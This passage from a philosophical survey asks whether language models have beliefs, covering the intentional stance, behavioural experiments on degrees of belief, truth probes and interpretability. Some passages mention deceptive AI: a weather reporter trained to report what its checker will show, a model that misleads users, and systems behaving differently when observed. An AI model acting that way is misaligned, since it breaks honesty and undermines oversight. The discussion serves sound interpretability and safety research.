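A drawback of this moderate realism is that two equally good interpretations can make different predictions, even about serious matters. Suppose that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Their accounts mostly agree, and both treat their failed predictions as noise, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. If Brown is right about that and Jones is right just as often on other occasions, Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about whose account gives Ella's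 real beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought the pattern would be real only if it matched a pattern of structures in the brain, which a researcher could in principle look for.

### The thermostat and the lookup table

McCarthy was willing to credit a thermostat with three beliefs. Dennett keeps thermostats at the bottom of a scale, although his comparative clause seems to rule out such beliefs, because anybody who knows that the switch closes below 20 degrees can predict the device completely. He is interested in how little the thermostat's supposed beliefs are about.

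A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer connected it to different equipment. Nothing inside it concerns heat in particular, so at most it "believes" that some quantity is too high or too low. Now suppose engineers add an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that the occupants can tell it they are cold, and enough geography for it to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Suppose it also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With every addition, fewer other jobs would suit the device, until it could hardly do anything but heat a house. Its states are then about heat in a much fuller sense. Dennett says there is no point in this progression at which real representation begins.

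*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* handles the thermostat differently, and suggests a *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. All this behaviour is united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly the same range of behaviour. A thermostat would presumably fail this condition, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. An advantage of the condition is that it does not depend on how clever the observer is.

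In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, in which programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. Their machine receives a sentence, finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, and anyone could use the intentional stance to predict it as well as they could predict a person at a keyboard. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

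The comparative clause doesn't help much here. "It finds the conversation so far and prints the next line" is a short description of the design, but predicting the machine's replies from it requires the whole table. If there were only ten sensible replies at each of a hundred turns, the table would hold $10^{100}$ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The intentional stance predicts the machine using far less information than the table contains, so the machine has beliefs by the predictive criterion.

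A defender of Dennett can reply that Block's machine is impossible. Dennett points out in *True Believers* that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so any real system with flexible behaviour must rely on compact, general principles. If so, predictive success is good evidence that a real machine is not a lookup table. That reply is reasonable for the machines we are likely to meet, but it doesn't answer Block. If his machine would have no beliefs, believing can't consist merely in being predictable as a believer, however reliably the two go together in practice.

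Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use a distinction from the philosopher William Child. According to *pure interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs if it is interpretable as having them. *Supplemented interpretationism* also requires some further condition to be met. They treat Dennett's comparative clause as such a supplement, which excludes thermometers. To exclude Block's machine, an interpretationist would need another supplement about how the system produces its behaviour. This would probably give the verdict most people want, but it would also make belief depend partly on the system's internal workings, which interpretationists had hoped to avoid.

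For existing systems, the two versions may agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a program in a simulated town that combined a language model with written records of its observations and plans. Its starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The program invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Little besides that goal connects these conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape.

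### New names for old revolutionaries

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models themselves. They test *bibliotechnism*, the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library, with no beliefs or intentions. On this view, its words have only borrowed meaning, like the name "Shakespeare" on an accidental photocopy. Lederman and Mahowald defend much of bibliotechnism. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from human text, if the model takes its words from that text and reliably combines them intelligibly because the text itself was intelligible.

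Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a historical figure, give that person an unrelated, made-up name and state true facts using it. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, which did not exist before the model drew them, and then uses the names to describe the picture.

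A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the new name gets its reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers in training, its developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald doubt all four proposals. For example, they conjecture that a model trained without such ratings could do the task well enough, and they point out that a randomly generated prompt might ask for an invented name without any user intending anything. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but it doesn't easily explain why a written sentence has meaning when the same shapes blown into sand by the wind do not.

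The interpretationist's simpler explanation is that the system intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This predicts both what it wrote and how it would answer further questions, such as where Marion Starlight was born. For Lederman and Mahowald, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts behaviour sufficiently accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains a falling apple at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground does, and more accurately. But a cellular account of why a woman buys coffee would be far more complicated than saying that she wants some, with little gain in accuracy.

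They conclude cautiously that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions. They don't claim that interpretationism is true, and they assume rather than show that models can do these tasks reliably. Suppose a reader gives interpretationism a 40 per cent chance of being right and thinks that, if it is right, these examples raise the probability that language models have intentions from 20 to 60 per cent. If nothing else changes, her overall confidence goes up by $0.4 \times 0.4$, or 16 percentage points. But if she began by being sure that language models intend nothing, she could reasonably take the examples as a reason to doubt interpretationism.

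A rival explanation stays closer to the training data. Human writing contains many riddles and novels with thinly disguised characters, so the network may have learned from them how pseudonyms work. That probably explains how it acquired the ability. But to predict its answers about Marion Starlight, one must add that it keeps track of who this particular name stands for. With that addition, the explanation begins to resemble the one it was meant to replace.

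### An experiment on degrees of belief

We can't judge from one striking answer how well attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour in general. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on many cases in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. For each case, they inferred a single number from some of the model's answers and checked whether it predicted the model's other answers.

The experiment covers three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model receives a patient's profile from a United States health survey and predicts whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it receives the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to a hostile side, and predicts whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it receives a description of a social science experiment with two conditions and predicts which produced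 the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case. Three were reports of likelihood: a number between 0 and 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

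Their statistical model assumes that a language model has a degree of belief $z$ in each case, between 0 and 1. Nobody observes $z$ directly, which makes it a *latent variable*, and it has to account for everything that the 16 outputs have in common. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, where 1 means yes, they assume

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

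Here $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the prompt but not on the patient or game. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, the more strongly the model believes that the patient is ill, the more likely it is to say yes. The chance of a yes is one half when $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, and this value of $z$ is the model's effective threshold for that prompt. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$, which ties $z$ to the ordinary probability scale.

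To illustrate the effect of $\beta_j$, suppose the threshold is one third. If $\beta_j$ is 4, the model outputs yes about 94 per cent of the time when $z$ is 0.5 and about 6 per cent of the time when $z$ is 0.2. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, the figures are about 59 and 41 per cent, so knowing the degree of belief would hardly help predict the decision.

Without the restrictions, a single number could fit any set of answers, because one could write all 16 into the decimal places of $z$ and read them off again. The formula forces $z$ to act as a degree of belief would. As a check, Smolin and Wilder also tried two latent numbers and, separately, more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

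### Three descriptions of one choice

Twelve of the 13 decisions come in matched sets. A model that has a steady degree of belief and is willing to follow instructions should choose the same way within each set. Let $p$ be the model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease.

One prompt tells it to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent, so it should say yes if $p \geq 1/3$. Another offers a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The expected gain is

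$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above one third. A third prompt says that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening then has an expected cost of $2p$, and screening has an expected cost of $1-p$. Screening is cheaper when $1-p < 2p$, which again means that $p$ is above one third.

If $p$ is 0.40, the bet gains 0.2 points on average, and screening costs 0.6 on average, compared with 0.8 for not screening, so all three answers should be yes. If $p$ is 0.25, all three should be no. Smolin and Wilder did the same for thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, with odds and cost ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to one. The three questions are equivalent for an agent that cares only about average outcomes. Someone who dislikes risk might turn down the bet at 0.40 without being confused, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such differences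 are irrational.

### How well one number predicted

Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula on most of the cases and tested it on the rest. In each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three reports of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions using the *concordance index* and $R^2$. The concordance index is calculated from pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers, such as one patient it would screen and one it wouldn't. It is the share of these pairs that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, compared with always guessing the average answer to that prompt.

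In all three domains, concordance for the most capable models was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and $R^2$ was between about 60 and 90 per cent. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores rose broadly in line with general capability. A higher $z$ made a yes more likely in the weaker models too, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold of $z$.

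In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of answer that they had not used to fit the formula. They fitted a version of it on two of the three ways of describing a choice and predicted answers to the third, or fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. For the most capable models, the ordering remained close to perfect, and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models lost much more accuracy. Predictions for Werewolf had a lower $R^2$ when the formula came from the other domains and only the likelihood reports served as evidence. This part of the experiment bears most directly on Dennett's claim, because a forecast that carries over from questions about kidney patients to questions about Werewolf is more than a summary of how a model answers one kind of question.

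A forecaster usually doesn't need all 16 answers either. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of $z$ inferred from all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power as the amount by which concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be $0.37/0.40$, or about 93 per cent. The stated probability was considerably less predictive for weak models.

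The matched decisions show where the weaker models fail. Among the three models Smolin and Wilder chose to compare, GPT-5.6 Terra's effective thresholds were closest to the ones in its instructions. Those of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B were further off, and those of Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models also had different thresholds for equivalent choices, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to give the same answer when the choice was described differently. Even so, Smolin and Wilder think it can be useful to ascribe degrees of belief to these models. The models' answers to differently worded prompts still rise and fall together, as though they drew on a common estimate that they don't reliably convert into numbers or decisions.

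One weakness of the comparison is that Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 of a model's answers were in the required format. This hardly affected GPT-5.6 Terra, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B lost 37 per cent of its Werewolf cases. The scores of some weaker models, though low, may therefore be too high if those models also answered less coherently in the excluded cases.

### What the reasoning adds

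A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may reason differently about the same case each time, because its output is partly random. Smolin and Wilder tested whether this variation changes the model's degree of belief. They used 30 cases from each domain and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, without having to give a number. It then gave five separate probability estimates from each piece, for a total of 750 estimates per model in each domain.

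The particular reasoning text typically accounted for roughly half of the variance in the stated probabilities. Suppose one piece of reasoning about a Werewolf player focuses on her evasive answers, and the five estimates that follow it cluster around 70 per cent. Another focuses on a vote that helped the villagers, and its estimates cluster around 40 per cent. If the reasoning had no effect, the two clusters would overlap completely, and if it fully determined the estimates, all five in a cluster would be identical.

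This is half of the variance among estimates for the same case. That variance excludes differences between patients, such as an elderly one with high blood pressure and a healthy young one, on which the estimates may well agree. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study, so the figure could be different for the strongest models.

A further test used 20 pieces of reasoning for each case. Answers that followed one piece usually predicted other answers from the same piece better than they predicted answers from a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin, but prediction across pieces was still better than chance. To forecast what a system will do, it therefore helps to know both which model it is and what text it has already produced. This also matters for whether a belief belongs to the model or to one instance of it.

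### Stated probabilities that don't fit

Other researchers have reported that language models' probabilities are less orderly than this. According to Smolin and Wilder, Pal and colleagues argue in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) that models' stated beliefs are inconsistent with their actions. Chen and colleagues argue in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) that models' probabilistic beliefs break the rules that probabilities should obey.

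These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient is ill at 60 per cent but declines a bet that pays two to one if he is. An agent that cared only about its average payoff would accept, so the model's decision doesn't match its stated probability. But suppose the model accepts the bet for every patient it gives at least a 65 per cent chance of being ill and declines it for the rest. Its decisions are then perfectly predictable from its stated probabilities, although the threshold is in the wrong place. The concordance index would be 1, because it measures only whether the cases are in the right order. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of effective with instructed thresholds would reveal the error, and the weaker models do badly on that comparison.

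Smolin and Wilder's experiment is a weaker test of whether a model's estimates follow the rules of probability. In one of the Werewolf games, the model takes one player's view, and two of the six other surviving players must be werewolves. The probabilities it gives the six should therefore add up to 2. Smolin and Wilder ask about only one target player, so they wouldn't notice if a model gave all six 60 per cent, for a total of 3.6. Their main tests also don't examine whether a model changes its estimate by the right amount when it learns something new. A model could therefore score highly on the 16 outputs and still show much of the disorder that Chen and colleagues describe.

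*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), by Yamin and colleagues, supplies much of the theory behind the experiment. It shows that if a number is the degree of belief on which a roughly rational agent acts, it must meet two conditions. First, a higher number should make the matching action more likely, which is why Smolin and Wilder require $\beta_j$ to be positive. Second, the number should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent used in deciding. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent for two groups of patients but screens only one group, and more people in that group turn out to be ill. Her decisions then used information that her stated probability left out. Smolin and Wilder looked for such left-out information in the language models, using the inferred $z$ in place of a stated probability, and found little in the capable ones, on average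 below 5 per cent in relative terms.

Smolin and Wilder add that people's beliefs are often inconsistent in the same ways, which is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence. But they didn't give the 16 prompts to people, so we can't say whether a concordance of 0.9 is high or ordinary for a believer.

### What a successful forecast establishes

For the strongest models, then, an observer can ascribe a degree of belief on a yes-or-no question and use it to predict their decisions about that question with considerable accuracy, including kinds of decisions she hasn't seen before. This supports using the word "belief" in research that needs it. For example, a model lies only if it says something it believes is false, so a test for lying assumes that the model has beliefs a researcher can discover.

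The experiment doesn't fully meet Dennett's comparative clause. Consider an online calculator that turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of kidney disease and compares the risk with a threshold the user enters. One number would predict all of its decisions about kidney patients perfectly, so they would be more predictable than those of any language model in the study. Few people would say that the calculator believes anything about the patient. Dennett can explain this, since the calculator's short formula predicts its decisions at least as well. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, but Smolin and Wilder compared their account mainly with more elaborate versions of itself, so they haven't shown whether it predicts better than a good description in very different terms.

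The prompts also told the models to give their reasoning first, so a capable model could write down a probability, compare it with the threshold in the instructions and report the result. This may be part of why such a model is so consistent, and a person might well use the same method with pencil and paper. It is less clear that the model would be equally consistent if its instructions contained nothing that led it to think in probabilities.

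Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and warn against assuming that language models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people. They studied only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and note that other tasks remain to be tested.

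The experiment also mostly leaves out desire. Dennett's predictor has to infer both what a system believes and what it wants, and a mistake about one can be offset by adjusting the other. Someone who never carries an umbrella may expect dry weather or may not mind getting wet. In 12 of the 13 decisions, Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the model a threshold or stated what was at stake, which left only its degree of belief to infer. Nobody tells an assistant the payoffs for everything it does in a working day, so a researcher predicting its behavior over that time would also have to infer its goals.

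## Looking for beliefs inside the system

Smolin and Wilder inferred degrees of belief entirely from models' outputs. This method can work well for a long time without revealing why a system behaves as it does, but the reason starts to matter when conditions change.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers reward it for answers they judge correct. Suppose the developers check its answers about wind against a second weather station nearby. Training could produce a system that gives its best estimate of the wind, or one that gives whatever it expects the second station to show. While that station works, both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards. If the station's wind gauge jams at zero during a gale and both systems can tell, the first reports a gale and the second reports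 calm.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong, or that examining the network would reveal which system the developers had got. But the two systems' answers depend on different things, so there is a difference to look for.

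Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give another reason to look inside, which is that the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't suit language models. An experimenter can pay a woman $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't, where $x$ is the probability of rain that she announces. If her real degree of belief is $p$, she expects to receive

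$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2],$$

which is greatest when $x=p$. With a degree of belief of 0.7, she expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care.

This argument is partly out of date. The most capable models Smolin and Wilder tested responded sensibly to bets staked in points, even though nobody paid the points out. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models do no long-term planning and only produce text, but newer systems use software tools and send emails, so there is more behaviour to study. They are still right that researchers with access to a network can read and alter every number in it and restart it from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

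### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small program, separate from the language model, designed to predict a property of a text from the model's activations alone. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences known to be true or false and run each through the model. They record a chosen layer's activations at the last token, train the probe on some of these records, and test it on the rest.

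Real activations consist of thousands of numbers. Suppose there are only two, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Three true sentences produce the pairs (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and three false ones produce (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The first number is usually higher for true sentences, but a 3 could be either. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of this kind,

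$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2,$$

here with weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, and answers "true" if $s$ is above 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if it separates true sentences from false ones.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations can be used to tell which of the test sentences are true, but the model itself might not use that information. The probe may also have found something that merely correlates with truth in those sentences.

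A third possibility is that the probe itself has learned to sort the examples. Researchers can check this by shuffling the "true" and "false" labels, so that they no longer mean anything, and training the probe again. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), which studies how models represent beliefs, including those of others, reports that probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. This suggests that the original probes had picked up real structure in the activations.

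### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding when a probe has found something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

A representation is accurate if what a probe decodes from it is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the system does its tasks well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a system trained on much of the internet should reasonably believe. Suppose a direction in a model marks as true whatever a certain conspiracy theorist would accept. It could be consistent, cover every subject and influence the text whenever the model writes in his voice, but it would fail on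 accuracy because it would mark many easy facts as false.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but their data included no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts in earlier work, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Other confusions are harder to remove because researchers can test a probe only on settled facts, most of which are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe could be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

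Coherence requires a system's beliefs to fit together. If the probe's reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.9, its reading for "Paris is not in France" should be about 0.1, and its readings for longer sentences that combine the first with others should also be consistent. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. A representation that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false fails this test, however well it does on other questions. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* found that prompt changes that preserved meaning could make probes less accurate at recovering others' beliefs.

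One can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a system's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues (2022) used coherence as their main guide in searching for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile as well, and argued that too many things other than beliefs are coherent. For example, a direction that marked what is true in some imaginary world could pass this test.

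The third criterion, uniformity, requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about numbers, but not about cities, isn't uniform. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the truth direction could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues have since proposed that models use two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that is sensitive to whether the statement is negated (discussed in Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*).

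Probes could fail on negations because they pick up two directions in a model's activations. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction tracks $\tau$ and the other tracks $\tau n$. Suppose a probe trained only on affirmative statements weights both directions equally, so that its score is $\tau + \tau n$. True affirmative statements score 2 and false ones score −2, so the probe separates them perfectly. All negated statements score 0, so the probe can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

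Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because without it, researchers wouldn't know where to look for a model's beliefs about a new subject. They allow that a system that tracked truth piecemeal could still have beliefs in some sense, though it would lack a single belief-like representation. Their list of criteria therefore combines different kinds of standard. Uniformity is mainly about what researchers can work with, while the fourth criterion, use, is closer to what many philosophers think a belief is.

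### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation to work out its output, as a believer relies on a belief. Information that is present but unused, like the record of a tree's age in its rings, would fail this criterion even if it met the other three. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, moved its activations along the supposed truth direction, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed.

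Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a less direct test, in which someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation affects its advice much as a belief would. Researchers often find it harder to predict how the advice should change, because they need some idea of the model's goals. A model that aims to mislead the user would also use the information that umbrellas keep people dry, but to give bad advice.

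Researchers have found that what they identify as a model's internal belief has effects beyond true-or-false questions. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models can retract wrong answers but rarely do, and that this internal belief causally influences whether they retract them. In models given further training, more accurate internal beliefs led to better retraction.

Many experiments push the activations along the probe's own direction, which may be the wrong choice. In the example with two numbers, the average true sentence is at (4, 2) and the average false one is at (2, 2), a difference of (2, 0). Adding this difference to a false sentence at (3, 3) moves it to (5, 3), where one of the true sentences is. Pushing the same sentence along the probe's direction moves it to (4, 2), which the probe also classifies as true, but this changes the second number as well. If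 that number represents the sentence's length, the push has changed how the system represents both the sentence's length and its truth.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 9-billion Qwen model and a 12-billion Gemma model on two concepts, truthfulness and whether a review was positive. A strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so they adjusted each push to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best direction for changing the model's behaviour, which was closer to the simple difference between averages.

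Under idealised assumptions, the two directions are different descriptions of the same pattern, just as both directions in the example come from the same six points. The difference between them therefore doesn't imply that the model has one representation that researchers read and another that it uses. But because the directions differ, the model may still use what a probe reads even if pushing along the probe's direction has little effect.

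### A test of all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to decoder-only models, the type of transformer behind most chatbots. They trained linear probes, with controls, on activations from the *residual stream* and on the outputs of single *attention heads*. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads move information from one token to another.

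Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also met the use criterion, because pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour. Coherence was only moderate in all the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with probes calibrated to give probabilities, and by testing probes on datasets they had not been trained on. On uniformity, they found that probes trained on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, especially in single attention heads.

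They conclude that the models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly holds that a state is a belief if it performs a belief's basic function. The moderate coherence is the main reason for caution, because without coherence it is unclear which belief to ascribe. If a probe's reading changes when a sentence is reworded, a researcher can't say what the model believes about the fact itself. The uniformity result is also weaker than it may seem. A direction trained on cities, numbers and animals together is useful for monitoring a model, but it would be stronger evidence of uniformity if a direction trained on cities alone also worked for numbers and animals.

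### Chalmers's thought log

A truth probe reveals at most how a model rates a sentence that somebody has chosen. Chalmers (2025) proposes a much larger project in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do in terms that people can understand. Propositional interpretability would do this in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, desiring or intending that something be the case. An example is the belief that it is hot outside.

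Chalmers argues that finding out which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. A system that represents members of some group being refused loans may believe that this often happens, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. These states would lead to very different behaviour.

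Chalmers's central challenge is *thought logging*, building systems that record all of an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. A log for a calendar assistant might show that the assistant gave a 90 per cent probability to the meeting being on Tuesday, formed the goal of booking a room, then lowered the probability to 5 per cent after reading a new email. Chalmers treats a complete log as a long-term aim but expects at least partial progress. Existing research has mostly looked for knowledge and belief, sometimes under other names. A thought log would also have to include goals, as well as propositions that no researcher had thought to test.

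The log would mainly record *occurrent* attitudes, the ones active at a given time, which Chalmers expects to find in a network's activations. *Dispositional* attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the network's weights. He is willing to replace "belief" and "desire" with more general terms such as "model" and "goal". Those terms apply even to a thermostat, so researchers could begin logging without first deciding whether AI systems have minds.

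Chalmers compares propositional interpretability with what philosophers call *radical interpretation*, which means working out from scratch what someone believes, desires and means. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person, including what goes on inside the head. Propositional interpretability is closer to Lewis's version, and it uses both behaviour and internal mechanisms.

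### Friedman and Duede's objection

Friedman and Duede object to a common method of looking for beliefs inside language models, in which researchers list the features of belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. They argue that this works only if the list excludes similar states, and that the four criteria don't exclude *acceptance*. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with the other things she accepts, can cover many subjects, and in some cases is true.

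Philosophers hold that belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. So to find out which of them someone has, we vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what she does. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse for this because they predict only whether activations go with the label "true". It would also be hard to use probes to show that a system had *fragmented* beliefs, meaning that different contexts bring out different ones. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe behaviour across many contexts first. They propose varying a model's training, instructions, prompts and available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use.

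They take a supporting example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change their electrical signals when they meet, to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish catching prey, they realised that prey produce signals over a much smaller area. They then applied signals to similarly small areas and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

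The best reply is that behaviour can leave the same question open, and a probe might help to answer it. Suppose a calendar assistant books a free room for Tuesday without checking the date, but checks before it books an expensive one. This could be acceptance, which varies with the stakes, or the assistant might have a steady degree of belief of 0.9 that the date is right. If checking loses 1 point and a wrong booking loses 5, the expected loss from booking without checking is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so it should book without checking. If a wrong booking loses 100, the expected loss is 10, so it should check. Its behaviour is the same on both accounts. A reliable probe for degrees of belief would read about 0.9 in both situations if the belief were steady. If the reading changed with the price of the room while the evidence stayed the same, that would suggest acceptance.

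Friedman and Duede could answer that researchers first have to show that the probe measures degrees of belief, and that this requires studying behaviour. That seems right, because researchers can identify a direction in activation space as a truth direction only by connecting it with sentences they understand and with what the model does. But it doesn't follow that internal methods have little to add. Friedman and Duede think such work is worth doing, and they acknowledge that some systems may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. The use criterion already requires a connection with behaviour, so the disagreement is largely about where to start and how much to expect from each method.

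### When behaviour and internal evidence disagree

Researchers already have two standards of evidence for belief, and both can apply to the same belief. The behavioural standard requires that ascribing the belief predict what the system does in new situations. The internal standard requires that the network contain something that carries the relevant information and that the system relies on.

Sadeghi and Becker give an example in which behavioural and internal evidence agree. They asked models factual questions, six times each. When none of the six answers was correct, they called the error confident if the model repeated its main wrong answer in at least four of the other five attempts, and uncertain if it did so in at most two. They then pushed the models' activations towards "unknown". This made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but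 only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. The consistency of a model's answers therefore helped predict the effect of an internal change.

When attributing a belief to a system predicts its behaviour well but researchers find no matching representation, they can keep using the attribution for prediction. They should also say that they haven't found how the system produces the behaviour, since it may store the information in a form that current probes miss. If a probe finds accurate information that seems to have no effect on behaviour, it is safer to say that the network contains the information than that the system believes it. That judgment could change if a better-chosen intervention on the representation changed the system's behaviour.

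The hardest case is when a probe conflicts with what the assistant says. Suppose a probe that has worked well on other questions indicates that the meeting is on Wednesday, but the assistant tells the user it is on Tuesday. The researcher should report both findings and look for further behaviour that would help explain the conflict. If the assistant is playing the muddled secretary and books the room for Wednesday when the role-play ends, it is reasonable to say that the persona believes the meeting is on Tuesday and the instance believes it is on Wednesday. If it books the room for Tuesday and otherwise acts as if the meeting is then, the probe is probably wrong about this case, even if it was right about the others.

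## What a system says about itself as evidence of what it believes

When a probe points to Wednesday and the assistant says Tuesday, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give the assistant's words. We give a lot of weight to what people say about their own beliefs. If a woman says she believes her train leaves at six, her friends will normally accept that she believes it. Philosophers call a first-person statement about what the speaker believes, wants or intends an *avowal*.

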